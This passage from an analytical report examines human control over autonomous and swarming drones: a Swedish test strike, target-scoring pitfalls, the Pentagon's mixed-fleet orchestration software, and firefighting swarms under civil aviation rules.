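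A small drone made by BAE Systems flew over a snowy test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The Swedish company Scaleout supplied the AI. People had set the mission's limits and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by with a continuous link but did not intervene.

The test therefore involved more human control than the headline of the Ukrainian summary suggests. People chose the area, software chose the target and a pilot could have stopped the attack. There were no other drones for it to coordinate with. The attack took place on a closed range where the organisers knew what every object was, so a poor choice of target would have wasted an explosive but harmed nobody.

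The label "NATO-backed" could also mislead. It seems to refer to NATO's DIANA programme, which, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, helps move private inventions into military use faster. Support from such a programme does not mean that NATO approved how the company's drone selects targets.

Scaleout's account, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), explains how such a drone works, though it may concern a different flight. It names a different aircraft, the Airolit S1, and different targets, including a radar vehicle and a missile launcher. It also describes a mission with no network connection, while the press account describes a continuous one. InternetUA also reports that BAE's press release about the event didn't mention a hit. Anyone citing the test as proof of what the drone can do needs to establish which flight they mean.

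In Scaleout's design, a camera and an onboard computer detect objects about 30 times a second. The software estimates each object's position from its apparent size, then averages repeated sightings, giving more weight to those detected with higher confidence. In the field tests, the estimates came within 1 to 2 m of the target's true position. A formula scores each object, and the drone flies toward the one with the highest score. If it loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and searches again.

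A drone with accurate target positions can still choose its target badly. Suppose the formula multiplies a target's value by the software's confidence in the identification. A radar vehicle worth 10 points, identified with 50 per cent confidence, scores 5, while a truck worth 4 points, identified with 95 per cent confidence, scores 3.8. The drone would attack the radar vehicle, even though that identification is less certain. Scaleout lets users configure the criteria for each mission, so a commander could rule out uncertain targets, but would first have to notice that the formula allows them.

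The ranking also changes as new objects appear, and the drone can switch to a more valuable target on its own. In a system where people approve strikes, designers would have to tie each approval to a specific vehicle. Otherwise an operator might approve a strike on a tank in a field and see the drone turn towards a radar vehicle beside a house. Testers should also check what happens after the drone loses sight of its target, because it may attack a similar vehicle that has taken the target's place.

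Scaleout describes the next step as coordination between several drones, which would share a record of what they had detected, divide up the search and pass targets to one another. Military units could also retrain the recognition software on their own data, and the company's platform could automatically send the combined update to whole swarms. The update would help drones recognise new camouflage quickly, but it would also change what every drone attacks, perhaps between missions, and so call for a new legal review.

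The table compares the attacks and trials whose human role is reasonably clear.

| Case | Who chose the area | Who chose the target | Who could stop the attack | Did the drones coordinate? | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Bakhmut | People | Software | Nobody | Unknown | One drone maker |
| Zaporizhzhia | People | People, as a type of object | Nobody | Single drone | Forensic analysis |
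| Swarmer missions | Operator | Operator, from marked video | Operator | Yes, on timing | Largely the company |
| Wales | Unknown | Software, with human approval | A person, at least before approval | Apparently | Press report |
| US live-fire test | Operator | Operator | Operator, at least before authorisation | Unknown | The manufacturer |
| Sweden | People | Software | Standby pilot | Single drone | Press report |

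The drones whose software has the most freedom to choose targets are not the ones that coordinate most. Near Bakhmut, software was completely free to choose targets, though the drones may not have coordinated at all. Swarmer's drones do coordinate, but a person still orders the strikes. The word "swarm" is therefore not a reliable sign of weak human control.

### The Pentagon's software for mixed fleets

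The US Department of War wants one operator to direct many kinds of unmanned vehicle together. On 19 November 2026 it announced progress on software for this, called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that it is meant to work with any vehicle and across several domains, such as air and sea. The department presents it as part of an effort to use cheap, expendable drones in large numbers.

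The programme began in January with a competition offering up to $100 million in awards. In *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, asked for software that turns spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for machines. Companies had to complete each stage to reach the next. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group helps to run the programme, wanted people to give orders by stating the desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language.

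An order that states only the desired effect is a form of goal-based control, and it can leave many decisions to the software. "Stop vehicles from crossing the bridge" could be carried out by parking a ground robot across the road or by destroying the first truck that approaches. If the software may choose between them, it decides whether to use force. To keep that decision with a person, the operator would have to rule out attacks explicitly, or the designers would have to require a separate order for each attack.

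Vehicles in a mixed fleet can respond differently to the same order, a difficulty that 24 identical drones do not have. An order to stop makes a quadcopter hover, and a boat may drift. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so it may circle over the houses the operator wanted it to avoid. Software that hides these differences makes orders easier to give, but the operator still needs to know about them. Engineers should therefore test an abort order on every kind of vehicle in the fleet.

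Donovan also said that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand clearly what the system is doing and why. That demanding standard may conflict with Donovan's accompanying aim of acting faster to overwhelm adversaries, because an operator who has to understand each action will sometimes slow the fleet down.

The announcements show that the Pentagon has funded the programme and moved it forward. One aim is to cut the operator's workload. An official is confident that industry will achieve this, but that confidence is not measured evidence. OFFSET is a useful comparison because its operators were most overloaded when communications failed and the software chose the wrong vehicles. Trials of the new software should reproduce those failures and record whether the operator still knows what the fleet is doing.

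The software doesn't by itself determine who chooses a target. One unit could use it to search for a missing boat and another to attack a convoy, so each use needs its own assessment.

### Fighting forest fires, and flying under civil rules

A civil swarm may be just as hard to steer, but nobody has to decide whom to attack. For *Drone Swarms in Forest Firefighting* (2020), Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues worked with two Swedish fire departments that already used drones. Drone operators and commanders imagined how a swarm could help them at a forest fire, and the researchers built a model of human control from their scenario. The operator would switch between controlling the whole swarm, part of it, a single drone and the equipment on that drone.

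For example, an operator might send the swarm along the edge of a fire, assign six drones to its northern flank and then turn one drone's thermal camera towards a smoking tree. The researchers warned that switching between these levels could add to the operator's mental strain, and said simulations should therefore include such switches. A test in which people only steer the whole swarm would make the job look easier than it is.

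In the fire study, firefighters helped describe how they would control an imagined swarm. They would choose the area and could redirect or recall the drones, while the swarm did much of the flying. Because the swarm was imagined, the study cannot show that this arrangement works. Mistakes could still be dangerous, for example if all the drones gathered over one hot spot and a crew elsewhere got no warning that the fire had changed direction.

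Civil aviation authorities regulate multi-drone flights mainly to prevent collisions and protect people on the ground. Under Part 107, the main US rules for small commercial drones, a person may fly only one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. Companies that stage drone light shows use these waivers to fly hundreds. In the European Union, an operator who wants one pilot to fly several drones generally needs authorisation from the national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment.

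The American rule sets a default of one aircraft per pilot, and applicants must justify any more. That is a better place to start than the largest number the software can handle, which is where announcements about military swarms tend to begin. But a limit on aircraft per pilot would be a poor measure of control over force. Thirty drones above an empty sea might flag no vehicles, while three above a busy market could flag more than one person can judge.
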